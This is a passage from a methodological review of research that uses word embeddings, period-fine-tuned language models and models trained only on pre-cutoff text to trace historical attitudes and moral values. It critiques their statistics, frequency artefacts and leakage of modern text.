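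The results for Asian Americans were more dramatic. In 1910 the adjectives closest to a list of Asian surnames, relative to white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". In 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". The surname method couldn't cover Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

### Moral sentiment

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) studied values more directly in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*. They classified words in three tiers. The first tier was moral relevance, or whether a word has to do with morality. If it did, the second tier classified its polarity as right or wrong, and the third assigned it to one of ten categories. These categories are the positive and negative sides of the five moral foundations, such as care and harm or authority and subversion.

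Each class has seed words whose membership the researchers take as given. The moral ones come from the same dictionary that Wheeler and colleagues used for their word counts, and the morally irrelevant ones are words that present-day volunteers rated as neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The simplest of the four classifiers, the centroid model, averages the vectors of the seed words in each class and assigns a new word mostly to the nearest average:

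$$p(c \mid \mathbf{q}) \propto \exp\left(-\|\mathbf{q} - \bar{\mathbf{s}}_c\|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{q}$ is the vector of the word being classified and $\bar{\mathbf{s}}_c$ is the average for class $c$. If a word is at a distance of 1.0 from the average for virtue and 1.5 from the average for vice, the model gives it a 62% probability of being positive.

To test the classifier, Xie and colleagues removed one seed word at a time and had the model guess its class from the rest.

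| Tier | Chance | Google Books, average for 1800–1999 | Google Books, 1990s | Corpus of Historical American English, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral relevance | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Polarity | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Category (ten classes) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The model did about as well across the two centuries as in the 1990s, so the moral vocabulary seems to have kept its broad structure. This gives some support for using the same seed words for the whole period. But the test shows only that words like "cruel" and "harm" stay near each other, and a classifier could pass it and still be wrong about what people thought of slavery.

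In the case studies by Xie and colleagues, "slavery" begins the nineteenth century on the border between virtue and vice, falls toward vice around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War, and ends firmly among the vices. "Democracy" moves from negative to positive and comes to be associated with fairness. Both changes fit the history well. The finer moral categories are less dependable, since the paper links early "democracy" with subversion in one place and with respect for authority in another.

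A change in a word's meaning can look like a change in morals, as "gay" shows. The model classifies the word as morally irrelevant until modern times because it meant "cheerful" for most of the period. Victorian authors had strong views about homosexuality but expressed them in other words, so a researcher who tracks only one word will miss them.

Xie and colleagues also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest changes. "Propaganda" fell furthest, which is plausible, but the ten largest falls also include "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion", and it is hard to imagine what moral reversal those could reflect. The researchers had no independent record to check this list against. They did compare the embeddings of the 1990s with a 2013 survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, such as abortion. The two broadly agreed, but a comparison at one date can't confirm a change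 over time.

### Changing words, stable negativity

*Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) covers 14 groups, including women, the Irish, the poor and the old. For each group, it ranks 600 traits by how much closer they are to that group than to a comparison group, rather than testing stereotypes chosen in advance. The differences are small in absolute terms. For example, "able" has an average cosine of 0.04 with words for men and −0.02 with words for women.

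At least half of a group's top traits changed from one decade to the next, but the average pleasantness of those traits showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. In 1800 the traits closest to Black people, relative to white people, included "lonely" and "deceitful", while in 1950 they included "untidy" and "devious". The traits associated with fat people, Native Americans, Asians and the young became more negative, and only those associated with the poor became more positive. Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023) reports a similar conclusion from a later study by Charlesworth covering 1900 to 2015.

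Survey results are quite different. In 1933, 75% of the Princeton students described Black Americans as lazy, but only 11% did in a repeat of the survey between 2000 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students became reluctant to admit to prejudice, and that books better reveal what persisted. That may partly explain the difference, but books also lag behind opinion. A history of slavery published in 1990 puts more negative words near "Black" even if its author is sympathetic, and reprints add text with old attitudes to the data for later decades.

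Their finding for Asians is also hard to reconcile with that of Garg and colleagues, who found that words for outsiders, such as "barbaric", lost their association with Asian surnames during the twentieth century. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods. Garg and colleagues tracked chosen adjectives against surnames, while the other study used group names and averaged the pleasantness of the traits most strongly associated with them. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so neither result reliably shows American authors' attitude towards Asians.

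The pleasantness ratings are modern, so this method has the same problem as word counts that use fixed ratings. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the ranking of traits by favourability in the Princeton surveys stayed much the same over several decades (a correlation of 0.88). Those surveys don't reach back to 1800.

### The frequency problem

The main methodological objection is that some of the measured change may not be real. Hamilton and colleagues had used their embeddings to propose two laws, that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones and that words with many meanings change faster than words with few.

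Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested these laws on two control corpora in which no word could have changed its meaning, so any change measured in them is noise. For the first, they sampled 10 million five-word phrases from Google's English fiction for each year of the twentieth century and shuffled them randomly among the decades, so that each "decade" was a mixture of the whole century. For the second, they drew 30 random samples from the single year 1999.

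A good deal of change did appear. The correlation between a word's frequency and how much it changed was −0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one. Frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in change scores in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one. Adding the number of meanings raised these figures only to 68% and 60%, so at most a small part of either law reflects history. Dubossarsky had helped to propose a third law, that typical members of a category change more slowly, and it also weakened considerably.

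Sampling explains much of this. A word that occurs 50 times in a decade gets its vector from a few hundred neighbours, and another sample of the same decade's books would supply different ones. A word that occurs 50,000 times would get nearly the same vector from either sample. Rare words therefore seem to change more even if their meanings are fixed. Compressing the raw association scores into a few hundred numbers per word adds to the effect because it distorts the vectors of rare words more. In the 1999 samples, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 before this compression and −0.793 after it.

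Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, so they analysed only words with more than 500 occurrences in both decades and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors to keep the vectors of rare words from changing erratically. However, Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for skip-gram embeddings. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts (2018)*, a survey of the field, called the existence of such laws of semantic change an open question.

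The objection doesn't invalidate the basic method, because words did move more in the real corpus than in the shuffled one. It also applies less directly to value scores, which don't measure how far a word has moved from its own past position. But random noise can still affect these scores, because it tends to pull a vector's cosines towards zero. A word that becomes more common gets a less noisy vector, so it could seem to acquire a stronger moral charge. This effect could explain why Xie and colleagues found that more frequent nouns moved faster towards moral relevance, although there are other possible explanations.

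### Controls that answer it

The most direct control is to repeat the whole analysis on shuffled text. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the score for "divorce" rises by 0.15 over a century. If a hundred shuffled versions of the corpus give changes between −0.04 and 0.04, the rise is very unlikely to be noise. If they often give changes of 0.15, the rise is not evidence of a real change. The mercy and punishment scores that Wang derived from the Old Bailey records failed a test of this kind.

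Shuffling the finished scores is easier, but it is a weaker test. Xie and colleagues' main statistical result was that abstract words gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones. When they put the 20 decades in random order 1,000 times, this result disappeared, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The steady growth of the corpus could still have caused it, because reordering the decades would also remove a trend with that cause.

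Researchers can also take equal amounts of text from each decade, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did, and compare only words of similar frequency. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* found that one set of group names was closer to words of disgust than another set of similar frequency, so frequency could hardly explain the gap. The study first confirmed that the same measure placed disease-causing objects nearer to disgust and fruits nearer to pleasantness. It also used a permutation test, which checks how often randomly regrouping the words would give a gap as large as the real one.

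None of these controls accounts for the changing mix of books in Google's collection. The effects of that change would appear in the real corpus and disappear in the shuffled one, just as those of a real change in attitude would. Repeating the analysis on a corpus with a steady mix of genres helps address this problem. Charlesworth and colleagues did so with the Corpus of Historical American English and found mostly similar results.

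### Contextual models

The embeddings described so far give each word one vector per decade, so "black" the colour and "Black" the group share a vector. Newer language models compute a different vector for a word in each sentence, which should separate the two. But a model trained mostly on modern text may not be able to represent word meanings from an older decade.

Ge, Gu and colleagues, in *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, tested four such models on the 1990s. They used the bias measure from Garg and colleagues and checked the results against the 1990 adjective ratings and census figures. Without further training, all four models matched the adjective ratings less well than an ordinary embedding trained only on 1990s text. After further training on about 30 million words from that decade, Google's BERT did better than the ordinary embedding on both benchmarks,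 but only when the researchers took the vectors from its lower layers (the early stages of its processing). GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two of the other models, still didn't do better than the ordinary embedding.

Ge and colleagues fed in each word without a surrounding sentence, so their test didn't use the main advantage of these models. It also covers only the 1990s, a decade whose English is close to the text BERT was trained on. The result supports training such models further on period text before using them, but it doesn't establish how well that would work for the 1890s.

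Asking a chatbot for a word's history is easier still. Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of meaning through time*, had several models describe the meaning of a term in each decade from the 1920s to the 2020s. The best models scored the maximum of 22 for factuality on "data mining", while the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored zero. They tested only one other term, "Michael Jackson". A good score shows only that a model can recount a term's history, perhaps from recent reference works.

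## Fine-tuning modern models on the books of one period

Period tuning links a model's answers to the books of one period. Researchers make several copies of a modern model, train each copy further on books from a different period, give every copy the same prompts and compare the answers. Without this tuning, a chatbot describing a word's history can draw on its whole training corpus, so nothing links its answers to one decade.

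Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the modern model and $\Delta_d$ the change that training on decade $d$ makes to them. If $s$ is a value probe, the difference between the 1950s and the 2010s is

$$s(\theta_0 + \Delta_{2010s}) - s(\theta_0 + \Delta_{1950s})$$

Both terms contain $\theta_0$, so researchers hope that the modern model's own attitudes will cancel out and leave the effect of the books. They would cancel exactly if the score were the sum of one part from the modern model and another from the books. Neural networks don't combine influences this way, so some of the modern model's attitudes may remain in the difference.

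Tuning a single model on all periods, with each text labelled by date, would cost less than tuning a separate model for each period. Dvorkina (2025), in *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, tried this with OLMo, an open language model, and found that date labels did little to improve its predictions of historical text. Tuning a separate copy for each period did better when combined with a component that learned how much weight to give each copy.

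### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, applied this design to 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. Their corpus, BookPAGE, has between 64 and 97 novels per decade, mostly from the lists in *Publishers Weekly*. Choosing bestsellers avoids one fault of Google's word counts, in which an unpopular novel has as much weight as a popular one. But the novelists are mostly white men, and a bestseller may be about another period, as with *1876*, a novel from the 1970s.

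The researchers fine-tuned seven versions each of Meta's Llama 3 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, one for each decade. They cut the novels into segments of about 8,000 tokens and turned each segment into an exercise in which the model had to complete a passage.

They then gave every version 21 unfinished sentences about people in particular roles, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The sentences covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Each model completed each sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions into categories such as "man", "woman" and "neither". The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's decisions by hand and found that 46 (92%) were right. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, and some of the shares the study reports are no larger than the 8% error rate.

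To check that the tuning had worked, the researchers measured the share of names of people, places and organisations in a model's output that also appeared in the novels. For the 1950s, this rose from 0.4% to 23.4% in Llama, from 1.5% to 20.5% in Gemini and from 1.1% to 17.0% in Mixtral. The models clearly learned something from the novels, but half of the ten prompts for this check came from the 1950s novels, and the researchers reported it only for that decade. They didn't test whether the 1950s model shared more names with novels of the 1950s than with novels of the 1980s, so training on any fiction might have produced part of the rise. The check also doesn't measure attitudes.

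### What the models answered

The study's main findings come from Llama. The share of chief executives who were women rose from 8% in the 1950s version to 22% in the 2010s version, with a jump from 4% to 12% between the 1980s and the 1990s. When the prompt was about a newly engaged woman, the share of answers with a female partner rose from 2% to 12%. The share of answers naming Islam as the religion of someone accused of defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%. Madhusudan and colleagues connect these changes with third-wave feminism, the growing visibility of gay people and the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

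The paper also describes the trends as consistent across all three models, but its full results, given here as percentages of 50 completions, don't support this.

| Answer | Model | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a woman | Llama | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| | Gemini | 20 | 28 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 22 |
| | Mixtral | 14 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 28 | 16 | 30 |
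| Woman engaged to a woman | Llama | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| | Gemini | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| | Mixtral | 16 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Monument vandal is Muslim | Llama | 22 | 34 | 18 | 36 | 26 | 38 | 48 |
| | Gemini | 22 | 40 | 32 | 34 | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| | Mixtral | 38 | 32 | 34 | 34 | 44 | 36 | 42 |

Gemini's share of female chief executives was almost the same at the end as at the start. Mixtral's share of Muslim vandals fell between the 1990s and the 2000s, although it should have risen if the September 11 explanation were right. On another prompt, the share of mathematicians described as Black fell from 28% to 6% in Llama but rose from 20% to 34% in Gemini.

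### How much of it is chance

Out of 50 completions, 8% is four and 22% is eleven, so the best-known result of the study rests on seven extra completions. The standard error of the difference, which indicates how far it would typically stray by luck alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{50} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. The observed difference of 14 points is two standard errors, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the two versions had the same underlying rate.

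That would be modest evidence even if the researchers had asked only this question, but they used 21 prompts. With the groups reported for each prompt, these give 68 series of percentages per model, or 204 for the three models. If no attitude had changed, up to about ten of these series could still show a statistically significant difference between the first decade and the last. Each series also contains 21 pairs of decades, so a researcher who looks for a jump near a famous event has a good chance of finding one. The jump in female chief executives between the 1980s and the 1990s was from two completions to six. The rise in Muslim vandals from 26% to 38% in the 2000s is only 1.3 standard errors, and Llama's figure for the 1980s was already 36%, one completion fewer than in the 2000s.

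The significance tests that Madhusudan and colleagues report compare the categories within a prompt. They can show that a model describes more chief executives as men than as women, but not that the share of women changed.

Some of the other changes are too large to be sampling error. The share of Llama's answers in which a woman cleans the house fell from 50% in the 1950s version to 18% in the 2010s version, a drop of 3.6 standard errors. The share in which a man cleans was 8% in both versions, so the answers that replaced the women were mostly ones that GPT-4 couldn't assign to either sex, perhaps cleaning firms. When the prompt was about credit card fraud, the share of culprits Llama described as Muslim rose from 42% in the 1990s version to 72% in the 2000s version. This is much better evidence of a change after 2001 than the results of the monument prompt, at least in Llama.

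Generating more completions would have been an easy improvement. With 500 per prompt, the standard error for chief executives would fall from 7 points to about 2. But it would still not include chance variation in which novels were available and in the tuning itself, because the study compares only one tuned copy of each model per decade. Ge and colleagues, who tuned BERT on text from the 1990s, repeated the training with ten random starting points and found that its fit to the period's surveys barely changed. A stricter control would be to shuffle the novels among the decades and tune the models again, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did with word embeddings.

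### Books or base model

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the answers reflect the novels rather than the underlying models, because fine-tuning made three quite different models more alike. Averaged over all decades, the nurse was a woman in 73% of Gemini's answers, 69% of Llama's and 72% of Mixtral's. The chief executive was a man in 47%, 50% and 53% respectively.

This is reasonable evidence that the shared training had some effect. But an average over seven decades can't show what caused the differences between decades, and it could equally reflect stereotypes that all three models had already learned from modern text. The models also don't always agree. After training on the same novels, the fraudster in the credit card prompt was Muslim in 32% of Llama's answers and 31% of Mixtral's, but only 2% of Gemini's. If the novels drove the changes, the three models' results should also rise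 and fall together from decade to decade. For female chief executives they hardly do, with correlations between pairs of models of −0.22, 0.19 and 0.27.

A further problem with the chief executive prompt is that the term "CEO" doesn't occur in the 1950s novels, so word embeddings the researchers trained on them couldn't score it. The researchers count this in favour of fine-tuning, since a tuned model can still answer. Yet the tuned model's idea of a CEO must come from its earlier training. It might combine that idea with what the novels show about company presidents, but the 8% for the 1950s is still partly a modern model's extrapolation.

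Another prompt describes a woman introducing her partner at an office party. The version of Llama fine-tuned on 64 novels from the 1950s gave her a female partner in 74% of its answers, the same share as the 2010s version. This figure is very unlikely to reflect the content of 1950s bestsellers. The model may have associated "partner" with same-sex couples because of the word's present-day use, or GPT-4 may have misclassified the answers.

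Some of the text these models generate plainly belongs to the wrong decade. A version of Gemini fine-tuned on novels of the 1980s described a group of men in tie-dye and backward baseball caps as having a "sassy 90s vibe".

### Convincing style, less convincing content

Passing the automatic dating test that Underwood and colleagues used was easier than convincing their human readers. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare the spread of dates the test assigned to each model's prose with the spread for real passages. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt included one sample passage and 0.350 when it included twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, trained only on old books, scored 0.006, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002.

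For the human readers, the researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One was an encyclopaedia entry on beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus and doctors now attribute to poor nutrition. Others described places outside Europe and went on to generalise about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs of questions and passages. They made five versions, each leaving out a different fifth of the pairs, so that every answer came from a version that hadn't been trained on the matching passage.

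Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned versions. But they found the task hard and agreed with each other only 79% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to fit 1914. Anyone who judges a model's historical values by reading its answers will face the same question, and even specialists don't agree on it.

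In a second test, a new group of experts saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real book.

| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real prose from 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

The tuned model fooled the experts fairly often, but they still preferred the real passage by almost two to one. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. Their evidence is indirect, because the human tests didn't include GPT-1914. Newer models write much better period prose, but Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that GPT-6 still exaggerates the manners of the past. They also found that tuning GPT-4.1 improved its style but lowered some of its scores for content.

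### Period versions of BERT

BERT, Google's model for predicting hidden words, is small enough for researchers to retrain many times, so they can test directly whether a tuned model reflects the attitudes of the decade its tuning text came from. If so, a 1950s survey should agree best with the version tuned on 1950s text.

*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test, using versions of BERT for the decades from the 1910s to the 2010s. The version that best matched a survey of gender attitudes did not always come from the survey's own decade, and adding more decades of text did not steadily improve the match. The study also compared the versions with the numbers of men and women in various occupations in the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. The pattern of better and worse matches across the versions was nearly the same whichever decade's figures it used. The study suggests that language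 records long-lasting social arrangements more faithfully than short-term changes of attitude. That may be right, but all the versions are also built on the same modern BERT, which could make them behave alike.

A result from Ge and colleagues supports this worry. Before any training on text from the 1990s, BERT matched the 1990 census figures for occupations better than a word embedding trained only on text from that decade. A model's agreement with a benchmark from a given period therefore doesn't prove that it learned the pattern from text of that period.

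*MacBERTh* (Manjavacas and Fonteyn, 2021) compares fine-tuning with training from scratch for older English. Manjavacas and Fonteyn trained a BERT model from scratch on 3.9 billion words from 1450 to 1950. They compared it mainly with a modern BERT that the Alan Turing Institute had trained further on 5.1 billion tokens from 1760 to 1900. One task was to match historical quotations to the right dictionary sense of a word. MacBERTh got 42.3% right, ordinary modern BERT 36.0% and the fine-tuned BERT 34.8%, so the extra training on old text made the modern model slightly worse at this task. The comparison between MacBERTh and the fine-tuned model isn't entirely fair, because MacBERTh's training text goes back three centuries further.

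Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?*, tested what they call historical bias. They gave three models 60 sentences with a missing word and scored each suggested word by hand on a scale from −1 for Early Modern English to 1 for present-day English. A model's score for a sentence is then

$$\beta = \sum_i p_i \sigma_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to word $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is that word's place on the scale.

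One test sentence asked whether men who are known sexual [blank] should "be given a platform". Modern BERT filled the blank with "orientation", "misconduct" and "minorities", and scored 1.00. MacBERTh's suggestions included "offenders" and "drunkards", and it scored 0.03. A BERT tuned on British Library books scored 0.00, but it mostly suggested word endings such as "-ly", which make no sense there. By this measure MacBERTh and the tuned model look almost equally free of modern language, although only MacBERTh produced much that a reader could interpret. The scale also counts "drunkards" as neutral because it measures the age of a word, not the judgement the word expresses. The test therefore probes period language, and a good score is not evidence of period values.

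### What remains underneath

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the leftover modern material more directly. They divided books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million words each. For each period, they tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B and trained a much smaller model from scratch. Training the small model took about four and a half hours on one processor, compared with about eight for the tuning.

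They tested both kinds of model on sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. One sentence was missing its last word, "pound", meaning a place where the police keep impounded vehicles. The dictionary's first example of this sense is from 1970. The Llama tuned on books from 1750–1820 ranked "pound" as the most likely completion, while the model trained only on those books ranked about a hundred other words above it.

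A right answer of this kind doesn't always indicate temporal leakage. The small model for 1750–1820 also ranked "line" fairly high as the last word of "the end of the line", a figurative phrase that the dictionary first records in 1948. The phrase never occurs in that model's training text, but the books do mention family lines that ended. But across the whole test, the tuned models were consistently better at word senses from after their period.

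The tuned models' grammar was modern too. Present-day English allows "Only Nina ever falls asleep" but not "Even Nina ever falls asleep". The tuned models preferred the first kind of sentence at least 92% of the time in every period. The models trained from scratch preferred it 0% of the time in 1820–1850, 33% in 1850–1880 and 91% in 1910–1940. Fittschen and colleagues interpret this as a real change in English that the tuned models obscure. The models trained from scratch are cleaner, but their general language ability is weaker. They got 67–72% of a broad set of grammar questions right, while the tuned models got 80–84%.

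Fittschen and colleagues used a light form of tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Heavier tuning on more text would probably remove more of the modern material. Still, training the Turing Institute's BERT on billions of words of historical text did not improve its results on the dictionary task.

Attitudes may be even harder to replace than word senses. Training on old novels changes a model most on the subjects they cover, and novels of the 1950s barely cover many of the subjects a researcher might ask about. On those subjects the model still relies on its earlier training. For the Llama and Mixtral versions that Madhusudan and colleagues used, this includes post-training, in which developers typically discourage prejudiced answers. If a model fine-tuned on 1950s novels declines to stereotype somebody, the reason may be this post-training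 rather than the novels.

The opposite error is also possible. A modern model has learned a great deal about the 1950s from later histories, films and novels. After fine-tuning on books full of period detail, it may treat that decade as the setting and answer with the attitudes that later authors attribute to it. Its answers would still change with the date of the books, as a value signature should. Researchers could test for this by fine-tuning another copy on recent novels set in the 1950s. If that copy gave the same answers as the one fine-tuned on novels written in the 1950s, the answers wouldn't be evidence of what authors in the 1950s thought.

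## Training models only on text from before a chosen date

Researchers can avoid traces of modern training by starting from random parameters and training only on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue for this approach in *History LLMs*. They write that modern models "cannot forget" and that no prompt fully removes their hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't un-know the war that followed.

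Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is attractive for measuring values. If such a model disapproves of working wives, the disapproval must come from text written before the cutoff, unless later text has leaked into the training data, which is hard to rule out.

### The main models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie, the largest model in this group, on English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 and earlier are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

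Göttlich and Voth's group in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with five cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to daily.dev. Such a family is useful for finding value signatures because its members should differ mainly in the years their text covers. Talkie and TypewriterLM, by contrast, differ in size and sources as well as in cutoff.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 to test whether a model trained on no modern text could work out modern physics. Its training text came from library books, the British Library and American newspapers, according to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. The model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* gives the total as 22 billion tokens. TimeCapsuleLLM uses London texts from 1800 to 1875, and *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) links to a 90-gigabyte dataset for it.

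Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish books and periodicals, and Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained one on classical Chinese.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Sources | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 12,262 classical Chinese books | Liu |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 90 gigabytes | London texts from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive | Kocur; Constantin |
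| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | Library books, American newspapers | Luo and colleagues; *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Harvard and British Library books, parliamentary and court records | Luo and colleagues |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47–349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | Polish periodicals and books | Kocur |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Books, newspapers, periodicals, patents, case law | Levine and colleagues |
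| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Historical text from before each cutoff | daily.dev |

Small models of this kind are cheap. Constantin spent about $80 on a whole project with a 340-million-parameter model, and Kocur spent about $104 on the Polish series. Text is the scarce resource. Kocur applies a common rule that a model needs about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, TypewriterLM's corpus would suit a model of about 2.7 billion parameters, but Luo and colleagues trained a larger one by going over the same text more than twice.

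Much of the text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same pre-1931 works in two forms, one typed by people and one produced by conventional text-recognition software. For a given amount of computation, models trained on the software's text achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on the typed text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. In a sample from the Polish corpus, Kocur found 45% of the passages too damaged to correct by hand.

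The cutoff is the date of the latest text in a corpus, and most of the text may be much older. TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but most of its text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so an attitude in its output could easily come from the 1850s.

### How later text gets in

Marks on the scanned pages are one source of temporal leakage. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses from their corpus. They report that a version of TimeCapsuleLLM still generates the phrase "Digitized by Google". This kind of leakage does little harm to a value probe because the marks contain no views on topics such as working wives.

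Later editors are a more serious problem because they add their own comments to the texts. Many of the files Liu used are twentieth-century editions in which modern notes alternate with the old text in the same style. After extensive cleaning, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Written Chinese changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790, so readers and programs cannot easily identify such additions by their language.

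Catalogue dates are often wrong or misleading. Luo and colleagues filtered Harvard's volumes by the main date in each record, but for a journal or series this can be the year of the first volume. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume describing the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia, declared in 1918, passed the filter. TypewriterLM then gave 1918 as the year the republic was founded.

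An early version of the model also contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The passage they found credits Martin Luther King's movement with bringing about the Act, so it introduced a later view of segregation as well as information about a later event.

Liu's Chinese books had no publication dates. The first attempt to date them used the first dynasty name in each book's opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. In the second attempt, a modern language model sorted most of the books by date using their titles, categories and opening characters, without adding any text of its own.

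Reprints and translations cause similar trouble, because their wording is newer than the original work. The Polish corpus includes 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this literary library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, which is more than a million words even at the lower figure.

Searching for late dates is of limited help because genuinely old texts can contain them. Text-recognition software had turned "1289" into "1989" in a Polish encyclopaedia, and a genuine comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), a Ranke-4B developer said that the team drops documents if the source's date seems uncertain, and uses the latest date if there are several.

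Better text recognition can introduce a new kind of leakage. Conventional software's errors look like garbage, but a modern model that reads images tends to produce fluent text even when it doesn't match the page. Levine and colleagues found that such models are prone to inserting modern facts, and the team is building its own recognition system for old documents.

In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko measured a milder version of the problem on 1,030 pages of Russian books from 1750 to 1800. The best of 11 modern models got 3.36% of characters wrong, compared with at least 21.55% for three conventional systems. But the models often replaced old spellings with modern ones. They preserved one letter, standard in the 1750s, at most 30% of the time. Some models made the opposite mistake, inserting medieval letters that printers of the period no longer used. Spelling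 errors are unlikely to change a model's moral attitudes, but they show that a transcript with few errors can still misrepresent its period in systematic ways.

### The president of 1936

Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's corpus with a classifier that looked for phrases too modern for a document's supposed date, but it missed some. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and named three laws he signed. It dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933.

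A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but nobody could have guessed the names of the laws. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They don't say how much late text would be needed to produce this knowledge, or whether that text affected anything besides the model's knowledge of events.

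### Modern influence through post-training

Post-training needs example answers, and people of the period aren't available to write them. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues began with old reference works laid out much like questions and answers, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. These books are authentic but not neutral for measuring values, because an etiquette manual tells readers how they ought to behave. Tuning on such books could make Talkie's answers more proper than most of the text in its corpus.

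In the next stage, Talkie generated several answers to a prompt, a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged them, and the training program adjusted Talkie towards the preferred ones. Talkie's average rating from Claude Sonnet for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the researchers tuned Talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this kind of training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists popular on the web.

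If a judge can pass on a preference for lists, it can probably pass on a preference for tolerant answers too. Levine and colleagues had the judge rate only how well Talkie followed instructions, but they didn't test whether Talkie's moral attitudes changed.

According to its model card, the tuning data for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* deliberately excludes strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". This is sensible for a model meant to discuss physics, but a mild answer from this version about empire or women's work might reflect the filter rather than the books it was trained on.

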